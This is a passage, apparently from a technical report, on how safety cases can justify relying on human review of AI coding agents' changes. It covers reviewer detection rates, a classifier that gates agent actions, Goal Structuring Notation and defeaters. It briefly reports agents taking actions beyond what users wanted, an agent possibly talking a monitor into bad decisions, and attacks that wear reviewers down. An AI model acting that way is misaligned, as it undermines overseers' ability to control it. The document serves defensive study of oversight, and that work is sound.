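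A reviewer's willingness to refuse is harder to measure. At He and colleagues' company, the proportion of pull requests that developers eventually merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, so reviewers had not started to let everything through. But developers also abandon their own pull requests for their own reasons, so an unmerged pull request was not necessarily refused. The merge rate also can't distinguish a reviewer who missed a fault from one who noticed it and gave way under pressure.

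### Independence from the agent

Many reviewers now use AI to understand code that AI has written. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews for the study suggest that the growing number of pull requests may push people towards these tools. The tools can help reviewers who check what they are told, but a reviewer who doesn't check may accept an explanation that contains the same mistake as the code.

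Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" in a 1997 paper. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study with expert developers that suggests a subtler form of it. The developers still made their own judgements, but reviews written by a language model influenced where they looked. They found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident.

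One remedy is to keep the agent's account of its work away from whoever judges it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A company could similarly ask its engineers to read the code before the agent's description of it.

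Reviewers who have no contact with each other can also fail to be independent, because they find the same faults difficult. Anthropic's experiment provides a rough measure of this. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the two checks had been independent, we would expect the testers to have caught about 16 of the 116. A safety case that multiplies the miss rates of an AI reviewer and a human reviewer could therefore overstate the system's safety.

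### Evidence that review does catch errors

People review some things much more actively than command prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or personal taste, but they show that people don't approve everything an agent shows them. Plans also arrive less often than command prompts and give the reader more to judge.

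People have stopped dangerous actions in real work too. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The collection can't show how often employees missed such actions, because nobody would have recorded the ones that went unnoticed. The classifier let 17% of the 52 through. Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks each action by hand, and advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

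Reviewers also engage with agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. More than 95% of the comments from AI reviewers concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked about testing, explained things and shared knowledge. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. These figures don't measure how many defects reviewers caught, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers have stopped reading.

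The outcomes at that company are hard to interpret. Human review fell, but developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the remaining reviewers and the AI tools caught what mattered, or perhaps the reviews the company dropped had never caught many serious defects. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that such measures miss some defects, outages and longer-term problems.

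An author would most like to know how often a careful engineer with enough time finds a serious defect in an agent's code, but the experiments above used command prompts, computer tasks or small groups. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests. Until there are more of these studies, a company that wants a detection rate for its safety case will have to measure its own.

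### How many defects get past the reviewers

A simple formula shows how coverage and detection combine:

Escaped defects per day = N × p × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of changes a day, p is the share of them that are seriously defective, c is the share that people review before release, and d is the share of defects in the reviewed changes that reviewers find and block. Coverage and timing determine c. The other five conditions affect d.

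The payment company has 40 changes a day, and the test behind G2 gives p = 0.02. If the engineers review every change (c = 1) and stop 80% of the defects they encounter (d = 0.8), then 40 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16 serious defects escape each day, or about one a week.

Suppose the company still relies on human review when it makes 400 changes a day, and has two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on it. If a change takes 15 minutes to read and one reading counts as a review, they can review 48 of the 400 changes, so c = 0.12. About 7.2 changes then escape each day, since 400 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.12 × 0.8) ≈ 7.2. That is 45 times as many escapes as before, with ten times as many changes.

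The volume accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor, about 4.5, comes from the rise in the share of defects that escape, from 20% to about 90%. If the company required two readings of each change, as H does, the same 12 hours would cover only 24 changes and about 7.6 defects would escape.

Hiring can remove only the second factor. To read all 400 changes once, the company would need 100 hours of review a day, or about 17 people at six hours each. If d stayed at 0.8, 1.6 defects would still escape each day, ten times the original number. To get back to 0.16, the reviewers would have to catch 98% of defects, or the agent would have to introduce a tenth as many per change.

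The result is also sensitive to the detection rate d, for which the example uses an assumed value. If the engineers reviewing 40 changes a day caught only 13.6% of defects, the rate for Anthropic's testers, about 0.7 defects would escape each day despite full coverage. This isn't a prediction, because approving commands is a different task from reading code. But it shows that a record of complete coverage is weak evidence that review catches defects unless the detection rate has been measured.

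The formula leaves out several things that could make the outcome better or worse:

- **Triage by risk.** The formula treats the 48 changes as a random sample. If the company could pick them so that they included half of the defective ones, escapes would fall from 7.2 to 4.8 a day. With perfect selection they would fall to 1.6. But if the agent labels its own changes as low-risk, mistakes in the labels could send the worst ones past the reviewers.
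- **Detection under load.** The value of d may fall as people read more, as it did for Anthropic's testers. The two reviewers could instead spread their 12 hours over all 400 changes, at under two minutes each. This would beat reading 48 carefully only if they still caught more than 9.6% of the defects.
- **The size of changes.** After the target at He and colleagues' company, the median AI-written pull request had 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others. If changes get larger, 15 minutes may not be enough.
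- **Other safeguards.** Automated tests could stop some defects that reviewers miss. The overlap in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to measure the two checks together before multiplying their miss rates.
- **Severity.** The formula counts every serious defect equally, although one like Knight Capital's could do more damage than hundreds of others.

An author could put the formula next to G3 in the safety case, with a source for each value and a date. Readers could then see that the growth to 400 changes altered N and c.

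### How Britain's nuclear regulator treats claims about people

Nuclear engineers have long had to justify relying on people in control rooms. *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) sets out what inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, should look for. Under these principles, designers should make safety depend as little as possible on human action, and justify how they divide safety tasks between people and equipment.

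ONR then expects the company that runs the site to systematically identify every human action that can affect safety during normal operation, faults and accidents. Engineers in the industry call a statement that relies on such an action a human-based safety claim. The company has to search for these claims rather than rely on whoever writes the safety case to remember them.

The company must also support the claims with evidence, putting more effort into the more important ones. It normally does this through task analysis, in which a specialist breaks the job into steps and asks what the person needs to know at each one, how long they have, what else they are doing and what they could get wrong. Inspectors also look at staffing, training, procedures and the layout of controls. If the safety case uses a probability of human error, ONR expects a human reliability analysis to support it.

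For faults that develop quickly, typically in under 30 minutes, the principles call for protection that works without human help. The payment company could adopt a similar rule. If a bad release can cause an outage within minutes, the safety case shouldn't depend on an engineer noticing it on a dashboard. The company would need to block the release or have software that reverses it automatically.

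Applied to G3, ONR's approach would make "an engineer finds and blocks a seriously defective change" a separate claim, with evidence for each of the seven conditions. Task analysis could show that the engineers have the right information and enough time, but it would provide less evidence about how many defects they find. A control-room operator often responds to a known alarm by following a rehearsed procedure, whereas a code reviewer is looking for a fault that nobody has described. The company would still need a trial with planted faults to estimate d.

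### When people cannot approve every action

The Singapore Consensus report says that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, it becomes impossible for people to approve each action. "Impossible" is too strong for the payment company's code changes, since 17 reviewers could read all 400, but it is fair for the tool calls behind them. If each change took 100 tool calls, the engineers would have to approve 40,000 a day, which would take 111 hours at ten seconds each.

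The Singapore report proposes that people make decisions at defined points instead of approving everything. The organisation chooses these points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The report cites Singapore's own framework for agents, which lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as triggers for human approval. It combines these checkpoints with monitoring, batch review of actions and AI-assisted oversight. Microsoft similarly argued to the US government that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

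Each of these relies on different conditions from the list of seven. Checkpoints reduce the load on reviewers, so attention should improve, but coverage depends on how the system identifies risky actions. Monitoring depends on timing. Batch review lets a person see patterns across many actions, but it protects customers only if the company holds the whole batch until someone has read it. AI assistance can extend coverage to every action, but it makes the review somewhat less independent. The report also mentions research on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, which could defeat a checkpoint that works well in ordinary use.

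A payment company that followed this advice could no longer use H in its safety case, because H requires engineers to read every change. It would need a narrower premise, such as "An engineer reads and can block any change to the code that moves money before that change enters the shared codebase." It would also need evidence that its sorting rule finds those changes, and a separate safety argument for the changes that nobody reads.

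## Recording the premise in Goal Structuring Notation

Once the payment company has found H, the premise that two engineers read every change and can block it, the company has to decide where to record H. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the symbol it chooses affects whether readers can expect evidence for H and how easily they can see what depends on H.

GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work on arguments heavily influenced its design. The rules below come from Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard, which still appears to be current. Adelard, which sells software for drawing these arguments, calls Version 3 the latest on its page *Goal structuring notation*. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025; revised January 2026), a machine-readable description of the notation, is also based on Version 3.

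### Six elements and two relationships

GSN has six core elements. The examples in the table come from the payment case, with a few invented additions.

| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a single proposition | G3: Defective changes are caught before release |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the goals below establish the goal above | S1: Argument over how often the agent introduces defects and how often the company stops them |
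| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Sn2: Review record |
| Context | Rounded box | A reference to background material, or a short explanation | C1: Engineering handbook |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | A1: Before any change enters the shared codebase, two engineers read it, and they can block it |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for making a claim or choosing an approach | J1: Most of the company's past outages began with a defective change |

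Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the notation. A SupportedBy arrow, with a solid head, can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. An InContextOf arrow, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can help support itself.

GSN doesn't allow an arrow from an assumption to a piece of evidence, so the company has to make H a goal if it wants to cite its merge log in support of H. GSN also doesn't allow an author to attach an assumption to a solution, so the company can't attach an assumption node saying "valid only while two engineers read every change" to the review record. It has to attach that node to G3 or to a strategy beneath G3.

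### What carries down the argument

A context node defines or limits the scope of a claim. Both context nodes and assumptions apply to the goal or strategy they are attached to and to the whole argument beneath it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so an author who needs it elsewhere must repeat it or link to it again.

When an assumption is attached to a goal, the author makes the claim only for situations where the assumption is true. When it is attached to a strategy, the author relies on it to argue that the goals below are enough to establish the goal above.

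An assumption node therefore states H without requiring support for it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that the author asserts as true. If an assessor asks for evidence of H, the company can correctly reply that GSN doesn't require any. Every argument relies on some unsupported statements, so authors need such a symbol, but it marks a critical safeguard the same way as a harmless convention.

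Carrying an assumption down can also make it hard to see what depends on H. Suppose the company attaches A1 to its top claim, G1, because human review concerns the whole service. It then doesn't need to restate A1 below. An engineer might later add the record of months without a serious outage several levels down, on another page. That evidence also depends on H, but review isn't mentioned anywhere near it.

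A1 would also apply to the test behind G2, although the test's result doesn't depend on anyone reading changes before a merge. If the engineers stop reading changes, the diagram shows that everything under G1 might be affected, but somebody still has to go through the evidence item by item.

Attaching A1 lower down, at G3, narrows the search. But assumptions apply to the goals below them, not those above, so a manager who reads only G1 will find an unqualified claim that the agent's changes won't cause a serious outage, even though G1 still depends on A1 just as much.

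### Common errors in GSN arguments

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates the confusion between context and assumption with a claim that a system fails less than once in a million years. The argument's author attaches a context node that reads "System X has no common-mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. The Working Group says an assumption node would suit this statement better, because the statement could be false and the claimed failure rate depends on it. In a companion example, the author attaches a fault tree, an analysis of how failures combine, as context for the same claim. The fault tree is evidence for the failure rate, so it belongs in a solution node.

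The payment company would make the common-mode mistake if it put "Two engineers read every change" in a context node. Readers generally expect a context node to describe what a claim is about, so they have less reason to ask whether the statement in it is true.

Claims can also end up inside strategies. A strategy should only describe the reasoning, so the Working Group would change "Interlocks used" to "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks". The payment company might write a strategy that reads "Human review stops the defects that testing misses". This contains at least two claims, that people review the changes and that they find what the tests don't. Because neither claim has its own goal, the argument below the strategy can't properly support either. Rewording the strategy as "Argument by appeal to human review" would correct its form, but the company would still need goals for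 the two claims.

The Working Group calls missing steps "leaps of faith". In its main example, the author supports the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe with the claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. A reader can't tell why the cage is enough. The corrected version adds a strategy of addressing every identified hazard and a goal about operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery. The claim about the cage then supports that goal. Authors can make the same mistake between a goal and its evidence, for instance by citing only a plant's design to show that the plant meets a requirement for defence in depth.

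G3 makes this kind of leap when it cites the review record directly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group considers it best practice for the goal just above a piece of evidence to state exactly what that evidence shows. For the payment company, that goal might be:

- G3a: While two engineers read every change, the company caught defective changes before release.

Adding G3a lets a reader compare it with G3 and see that G3 omits the clause about the engineers. This is probably the simplest way to expose H in GSN, because it needs only one extra box, but it depends on the author describing the record fully. If G3a said only "The company has caught defective changes in the past", a reader could still see the move from past to present, but not the part people played in catching those changes.

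The Working Group also warns against words that mean little unless the author defines them in terms a reader can verify, including "appropriate", "effective" and "timely". To define both adjectives in a claim of "effective and timely human review", the company would have to say how many defects reviewers must find and by when. Another warning is against starting too low, with a top claim such as "Interlocks fitted to machinery" instead of one about the risk that the interlocks reduce. A company that began with "Every change has an approver" could fully prove its claim without arguing that approval stops defects.

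### The staged review and its check for implicit elements

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that reviewers work through an argument in stages, and stop if a problem at one stage would undermine the next. On the payment company's original case, in which G3 cites the record directly, the stages would go roughly as follows:

1. The reviewer identifies the claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. This takes a few minutes, because the case is short.
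2. The reviewer checks the structure for loops, claims without support and evidence with no clear role. The case passes, and software could have done much of this check.
3. The reviewer asks whether the author has expressed enough of the argument for a reader to understand it fully, since elements are often implicit.
4. The reviewer asks whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion.
5. The reviewer audits the evidence, checking that each item exists, supports its claim and is trustworthy.

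Stage 3 is the best chance to find H early. A reviewer could ask the company to add a strategy explaining how a record of old changes supports a claim about new ones, and the company could hardly write one without mentioning the engineers.

However, the Working Group describes stage 3 as a check on understanding. The reviewer asks for more explanation or context where the argument is hard to follow without it, and G3 is easy to follow. A reviewer who knows how the company used to work will assume H without noticing. The Working Group notes that authors easily skip steps that seem obvious to them, and a colleague who reviews the case may find the same steps obvious. Stage 3 would be more demanding if the reviewer also applied the negation test to G3.

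If the reviewer misses H at stage 3, they might still find it at stage 4, when they consider six attributes of the argument, including relevance and dependency. The Working Group's example of doubtful relevance is a claim about a new version of some software that cites tests of an old version. The payment company similarly cites evidence from an old way of working to support a claim about a new one. Dependency concerns evidence that looks independent but isn't, such as two analyses that start from the same flawed model. The review record and the months without an outage have this problem, because both depend on the same engineers reading the changes.

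Stage 4 takes more effort and more knowledge of the system. To question the record's relevance, the reviewer has to know that the agent now merges its own changes, which the safety case doesn't mention. During the evidence audit, the reviewer also considers facts that the author left out. The Working Group calls this one of the hardest parts of the work because there is no limit to what might be missing.

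### Four ways to write human review into the payment case

The company now decides to state H. Whichever symbol it chooses, it keeps this part of the argument:

- G3: Defective changes are caught before release.
- S2: Argument from the past performance of the review process.
- G3a: While two engineers read every change, the company caught defective changes before release.
- Sn2: Review record.

**As context.** The company attaches a reference to G3:

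- C1: Change process, as described in the engineering handbook.

The handbook requires two reviewers. A reader could ask whether C1 points to the current edition or limits "changes" in G3 to those that follow the handbook's process. If it limits them, G3 covers none of today's changes once the agent merges all its own work. Nobody could then show that G3 is false, but it would no longer support G1, which is about everything the agent changes. The reader has to notice that C1 limits the scope of G3 but not of G1.

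**As an assumption.** The company attaches H to S2, where the reasoning needs it:

- A1: Before any change enters the shared codebase, two engineers read it, and they can block it.

A reader can now dispute H directly. An engineer who knows about the change in permissions will see that A1 is false. An outside assessor can ask whether A1 is true but has no evidence to examine. The company could leave A1 in place for years without breaking the notation's rules.

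**As a goal with evidence.** The company places two more goals under S2, beside G3a:

- G4: Before any change enters the shared codebase, two engineers read it, and they can block it.
- Sn3: Merge log and permission settings for the past month.
- G5: At the current volume, the engineers find at least 80% of serious defects in the changes they read.
- Sn4: Results of a trial with planted defects.

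G4 uses the same words as A1, but the company now has to produce evidence for them. G5 is there because H doesn't cover attention, understanding or the other conditions that make reading a change useful. A reader can challenge either claim, its evidence, or the assertion that the goals under S2 are together enough for G3. For instance, they might object that a merge log records approvals but can't show that anyone read the code, or that 80% detection doesn't justify G3, which seems to say that the company catches every defective change.

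When the agent merges its own work at 400 changes a day, the company can't support G4 at all. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors in this position to look for more evidence and, if there is none, to weaken the claim to fit the evidence they have. They then have to revisit every claim above it. If engineers read only the changes to code that moves money, the company has to limit G4 to those changes and G3 to defects in that code. It then has to either narrow G1 or add a separate argument about the rest of the service.

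**As an assumption with a confidence argument.** Version 3 lets an author mark part of an argument with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, that refers to a separate argument for trusting that part. Graydon writes that Hawkins and colleagues proposed this division in 2011 so that the main argument could explain why a system is safe and another could explain why people should have confidence in the main argument.

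It is unclear whether the square can go on an assumption node. One definition in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), allows it. The issued standard mentions only elements that refer to a document or other artefact, such as solutions and context. The standard also allows a square on either kind of arrow, so the company can safely put one on the InContextOf arrow between S2 and A1.

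The standard's example, a hypothetical insulin pump, shows what the separate argument might contain. One doubt is that the word processor could have corrupted the pump's design document. The author answers that nobody has reported such faults, and that tests of the finished pump limit how much an error in the document would matter. The payment company could follow the same pattern, using the formula for escaped defects and the figures from its early days of 40 changes a day:

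- CG1: Confidence in A1 is sufficient.
- CG2: The doubt that some changes bypass review is acceptable.
- CG3: An audit of last month's merges found none without two reviewers.
- CG4: If one change in 20 went unread, escaped defects would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.19 a day.

A reader could question the audit in CG3 or the assumed detection rate in CG4. They could also point out that CG4 covers only a small lapse, so it gives the company no reason to be relaxed about losing review altogether.

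A confidence argument gives the assessor much more to examine than a bare assumption does. But people who read only the main diagram will see just A1 and a small square, and may think someone else has read the confidence argument behind the square.

### When to promote the premise to a goal

A premise should become a goal if the safety argument depends on it, it could plausibly fail, and the organisation can gather evidence about it. H qualifies, because the payment company keeps the merge log and could run a trial with planted defects next month.

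An assumption node is a better place for a premise that is stable or that the company cannot check. "The bank processes each confirmed payment request once" might be an example if the bank doesn't let customers inspect its systems. Even then, the company should say who it thinks is responsible for making the assumption true.

A company can use GSN's hollow diamond, which marks a goal as undeveloped, when it knows it needs evidence but doesn't yet have any. RobotCorp's engineers, who replaced an assumption about oversight with a claim they have yet to test, could mark that claim with the diamond. The diamond shows that the argument is unfinished, so a reader is less likely to overlook the missing evidence than if the claim were written as an assumption.

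Confidence arguments work best for doubts about the quality of evidence or documents. Human review stops defects, so it is part of the reason the payment service is safe. If the company argues for it only in a separate document, the main argument omits one of its most important steps.

Each premise promoted to a goal makes the diagram larger and gives somebody evidence to maintain, and the Working Group warns authors against adding unnecessary low-level claims about evidence. G4 can also become outdated if the company never replaces the merge log that supports it.

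### Graydon's criticism of context

Graydon objects that GSN's authoritative texts let people interpret a context node in incompatible ways. He was writing about Version 1 of the standard, from 2011, which told authors not to use context for information meant to support a claim. But Hawkins and colleagues proposed arguments that used context as an implicit premise. For instance, attaching a list of hazards also asserted that the list was complete.

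Graydon describes how this could go wrong when two people split the review of a large argument. The person reviewing the top part thinks the list only explains what "hazards" means and sees nothing to check. The person reviewing a lower part thinks the list's completeness is a premise that the first reviewer has already checked. Neither checks it, so the system could go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed. If the payment company attached its handbook as context, two reviewers could miss H in the same way.

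His remedy is to use context only for explaining terms. Each node would take the form "X: Y", and readers would judge the argument as though Y replaced X throughout the part it covers. The company might try this:

- C1: Caught: found and blocked by one of the two engineers who read every change.

After the substitution, G3 becomes the claim that one of the two engineers who read every change finds defective changes and blocks them before release. H is now part of the claim, so the company has to support it. Graydon also advises against giving familiar words a meaning that might mislead readers. The use of "caught" comes close to that, so the company would do better to write the longer sentence in G3.

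Graydon reworks the insulin pump example and states the completeness of the hazard list as a separate goal. He accepts that his rule would make some arguments wordier. He also found very few published examples, so he couldn't be certain that the rule would serve every purpose people use context for.

Tim Kelly, whose 1998 thesis was one of the first specifications of GSN, offered a partial answer in discussion with Graydon. He suggested that context carries down the understanding it gives the reader, not the contents of the document. On that view, a reference to the handbook clarifies "changes" in G3 but doesn't make the handbook's rule about two reviewers a premise.

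Version 3 addresses the problem without adopting Graydon's rule. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group still says that context shouldn't support a claim. Its new guidance on confidence arguments also gives the example of an insulin pump whose design document is attached as context. That document needs one argument that it is trustworthy and another that it is appropriate for its use. Claim points on the context node and its arrow would alert Graydon's two reviewers that there was something to check, but only if the author adds them. A company can avoid the ambiguity by following Graydon's rule anyway, since Version 3 allows context nodes that only define a term.

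### When the developer and the deployer rely on each other

A similar misunderstanding can arise between organisations. GSN lets authors divide a large argument into modules, which different teams or companies can write separately. Suppose the company that developed the coding agent publishes a module containing:

- DG1: The agent is acceptably safe for maintaining payment software.
- DA1: The customer's engineers review every change before release.

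The payment company cites DG1 in its own safety case and adds an assumption:

- A2: The developer has shown that the agent can merge its own changes safely.

Each document makes sense on its own. The developer relies on the customer to review changes, but the customer has stopped reviewing them because it relies on the developer. Nobody reads the changes, even though both companies have written down their assumptions.

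GSN has several rules that should expose this. The payment company cites DG1 as an away goal, which is a reference to a claim in another module. By doing so, it asserts that the context of DG1 is consistent with its own context and assumptions. The developer publishes an interface listing the claims that others may cite. It can hide the rest of its argument to protect commercial secrets, but beside each claim it must list every context, assumption and justification that applies, including any attached higher in the argument. DA1 should therefore appear next to DG1, where the payment company can read it.

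The two companies can then record how their modules fit together in an inter-module contract, either as a table or as a GSN argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group sets out four steps. The companies match claims that need support with claims that provide it, check that the context on both sides is compatible, confirm that every cross-reference exists, and decide whether the support is sufficient. In the group's example of a failed contract, a claim must hold seven days a week but has support only for Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid however good the weekday evidence is. DA1 should fail the second step in the same way, because it requires a review that the payment company no longer performs.

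The second step works less well when one party has left its practice unstated. If the payment company's case doesn't say who reads changes, nothing in it contradicts DA1, and a hurried checker may conclude that the two modules are compatible. The developer can prevent this by making review a goal instead of an assumption. GSN has a marker for goals that need support from another module under a contract, and authors can't use it on assumptions. The first step would then produce a table like this one:

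| Goal | Required by | Addressed by |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's engineers review every change before release | Developer's module | |

The empty cell shows that nobody has taken responsibility for the review. To fill it, the payment company would need a goal such as G4, supported by evidence. If the company could offer only a review of code that moves money, the fourth step would show that this support was weaker than the developer required. The company would then have to find another argument for the remaining changes, or ask the developer for a claim that doesn't depend on people reading them.

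Modules may support each other, provided that they don't create a loop. Suppose the payment company's engineers read only the changes that the agent labels as risky, because the developer claims that the labels are reliable. If the developer makes that claim because it expects customers' engineers to correct wrong labels, each company's argument depends on the other's. Such a loop may be hard for either company to see if the developer's interface hides the reasoning behind its claim.

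Contracts also need rechecking after a change. The Working Group reminds authors that other people may be citing their public claims, and suggests giving a claim a new identifier when its scope or context changes. A new identifier would help if the developer altered DG1, but not when the payment company gave the agent permission to merge, because the developer's module would stay the same. The payment company itself would have to reopen the contract.

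All these checks depend on somebody thinking to write DA1. If the developer has never considered who reads the agent's changes, the interface won't mention review, and the contract could pass all four steps. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that deciding which context to record is extremely difficult for complex systems. It suggests checklists built from expert knowledge and well-known errors, such as two modules using different units of measurement. For an AI agent, the checklist should cover who reads each action before it takes effect and whether that person can stop it.

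## Using defeaters to force the premise into the open

A reviewer who checks whether an argument seems complete may unknowingly supply H, the premise that two engineers read every change and can block it. This mistake is harder to make when the reviewer is asked for defeaters, a term engineers took from philosophy for the reasons an argument might fail.

### Pollock's red light

The philosopher John Pollock studied reasoning in which premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls such support a prima facie reason. It creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion, but later information can overturn that presumption. If an object looks red, you have a prima facie reason to believe it is red.

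Suppose a friend who has seen the object in daylight tells you that it is white. This is a rebutting defeater, because it gives you a reason to deny the conclusion that the object is red. Suppose instead you learn that red lights are shining on the object, and that such lights can make things look red when they aren't. The object's appearance is now weak evidence that it is red, though you still have no reason to think it isn't. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion.

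Pollock observed that every theory of this kind of reasoning included rebutting defeaters, but that people sometimes overlooked undercutting ones. An assessor at the payment company could easily make the same mistake. If the agent merges its own changes and no outage follows, nothing rebuts G3, the claim that defective changes are caught before release. Like the red light, the new permission doesn't show that defects are getting through, but the old review record would look the same whether they were or not.

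A defeater can also be defeated. If you discover that the red lights were off when you looked at the object, you can go back to believing that it is red.

Scott Sturgeon contends that an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what the original belief was based on. Casullo (2018) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The dispute matters less for a safety case, which should state what each claim is based on. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two types leave out some important ways of attacking an argument. Assurance engineers generally use a third type as well.

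### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, built a method around defeaters. They began with Francis Bacon's idea that we support a hypothesis by ruling out the ways in which it could be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write an argument like this:

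If E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are part of the formula because nobody can list every exception.

They adapt an example from Toulmin, in which Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. Three types of defeater could affect this argument:

- **Rebutting:** Harry has renounced his citizenship. The claim is false.
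- **Undermining:** Harry was actually born in London. The evidence is false, although he may still be British.
- **Undercutting:** Harry's parents were both foreigners who weren't legally settled in Bermuda. The evidence is true, but his birthplace no longer establishes his citizenship. He may have acquired it some other way.

They took the undermining type from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken.

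The step from Harry's birthplace to his citizenship also relies on the rule that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen. Safety cases usually show such a rule only as an arrow between two boxes. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein give the rule its own box in a diagram they call a confidence map. They begin rebutting and undercutting defeaters with "Unless" and undermining defeaters with "But".

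In their worked example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. One piece of evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities, and the argument relies on the rule that if a review finds none, the markings are unambiguous. The review could have examined an old design, which would undermine the evidence, or the review process could have been deficient, which would undercut the rule. The other evidence is logs showing no user errors. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, or the users or conditions may have been atypical.

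That makes six doubts, counting only the most specific ones, since each of these replaces part of a more general doubt. The example treats four as removed and expresses confidence in the claim as 4|6, read as "four out of six". The two residual doubts are that the users may be untypical and that the conditions may be untypical.

A branch ends when the author decides that no further doubt would be credible, and the diagram shows this with a shaded circle. If a defeater turns out to be true, the author must either fix the system or narrow the claim. For a system that sometimes fails in the cold, the 2012 report suggests telling customers not to use it below freezing.

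### Seven doubts about G3

The payment company can try this method while the agent is still making 40 changes a day and two engineers approve each one. It first has to narrow G3, which as written doesn't allow a single miss. Suppose it changes G3 to "The company catches at least 80% of seriously defective changes before release."

The evidence is a review record, kept up to date, that names the two engineers who approved each change. The company then writes down the rule it has been relying on:

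- IR1: If two engineers approve every change, the company catches at least 80% of the seriously defective ones before release.

Next it asks what would show that G3 is false, how the record could be wrong, and when the company could still miss too many defects even though two engineers approved every change. It arrives at seven defeaters. The results of its checks are invented, like the rest of the example.

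| Defeater | At 40 changes a day | After the agent merges its own work |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (rebutting): Unless too many defective changes reach customers with no approval | Removed. The permission settings require two approvals, and an audit found no exceptions | Reopened. The settings let the agent merge alone |
| UM1 (undermining): But an approval does not show that anyone read the change | Open | Open |
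| UM2 (undermining): But the record does not cover the changes the company releases now | Removed. The record runs up to last week | Reopened. The record has no approvals for the agent's latest changes |
| UC1 (undercutting): Unless the engineers lacked time | Open. Nobody has measured how long a careful reading takes | Open |
| UC2 (undercutting): Unless the engineers lacked information | Removed. A check found that the review page shows everything an engineer needs | Still removed |
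| UC3 (undercutting): Unless the engineers lacked the authority to refuse | Removed. Either engineer can block a merge, and both have done so on release days | Reopened. Neither engineer can block the agent's merges |
| UC4 (undercutting): Unless faults in the agent's code are harder to spot than faults in colleagues' code | Open. Nobody has run a trial | Open |

The company's score starts at 4|7 and falls to 1|7 when the agent gets permission to merge. UC2 is the only doubt still removed. The review page is as informative as before, but nobody is looking at it.

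R1 is open again but not confirmed, because automated tests may be stopping the defects that people used to catch. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes "uneliminating" a defeater when counter-evidence appears. Someone still has to notice that the new permission affects the safety case. The company can make this easier by recording why it considered each doubt removed. R1 and UC3 both depend on the permission settings, so anyone about to change those settings could search the records for them and find both.

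Whether UM1 is an undermining or an undercutting defeater depends on what the company calls its evidence. If the company calls it a "review record", UM1 is the claim that it isn't really one, which is an undermining defeater. If the company calls it a "record of approvals", the evidence is accurate, and the same doubt becomes an undercutting defeater about what approvals prove. The company needn't take long to decide between the two, as long as the doubt is on the list.

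### Why undercutting defeaters are the most useful

To look for rebutting defeaters, the company examines incidents and escaped defects. To look for undermining defeaters, it checks whether the record is genuine and current. It can do both without stating why the record is supposed to support G3. To look for undercutting defeaters properly, it has to write a rule like IR1, because it can't list the exceptions to an unstated rule.

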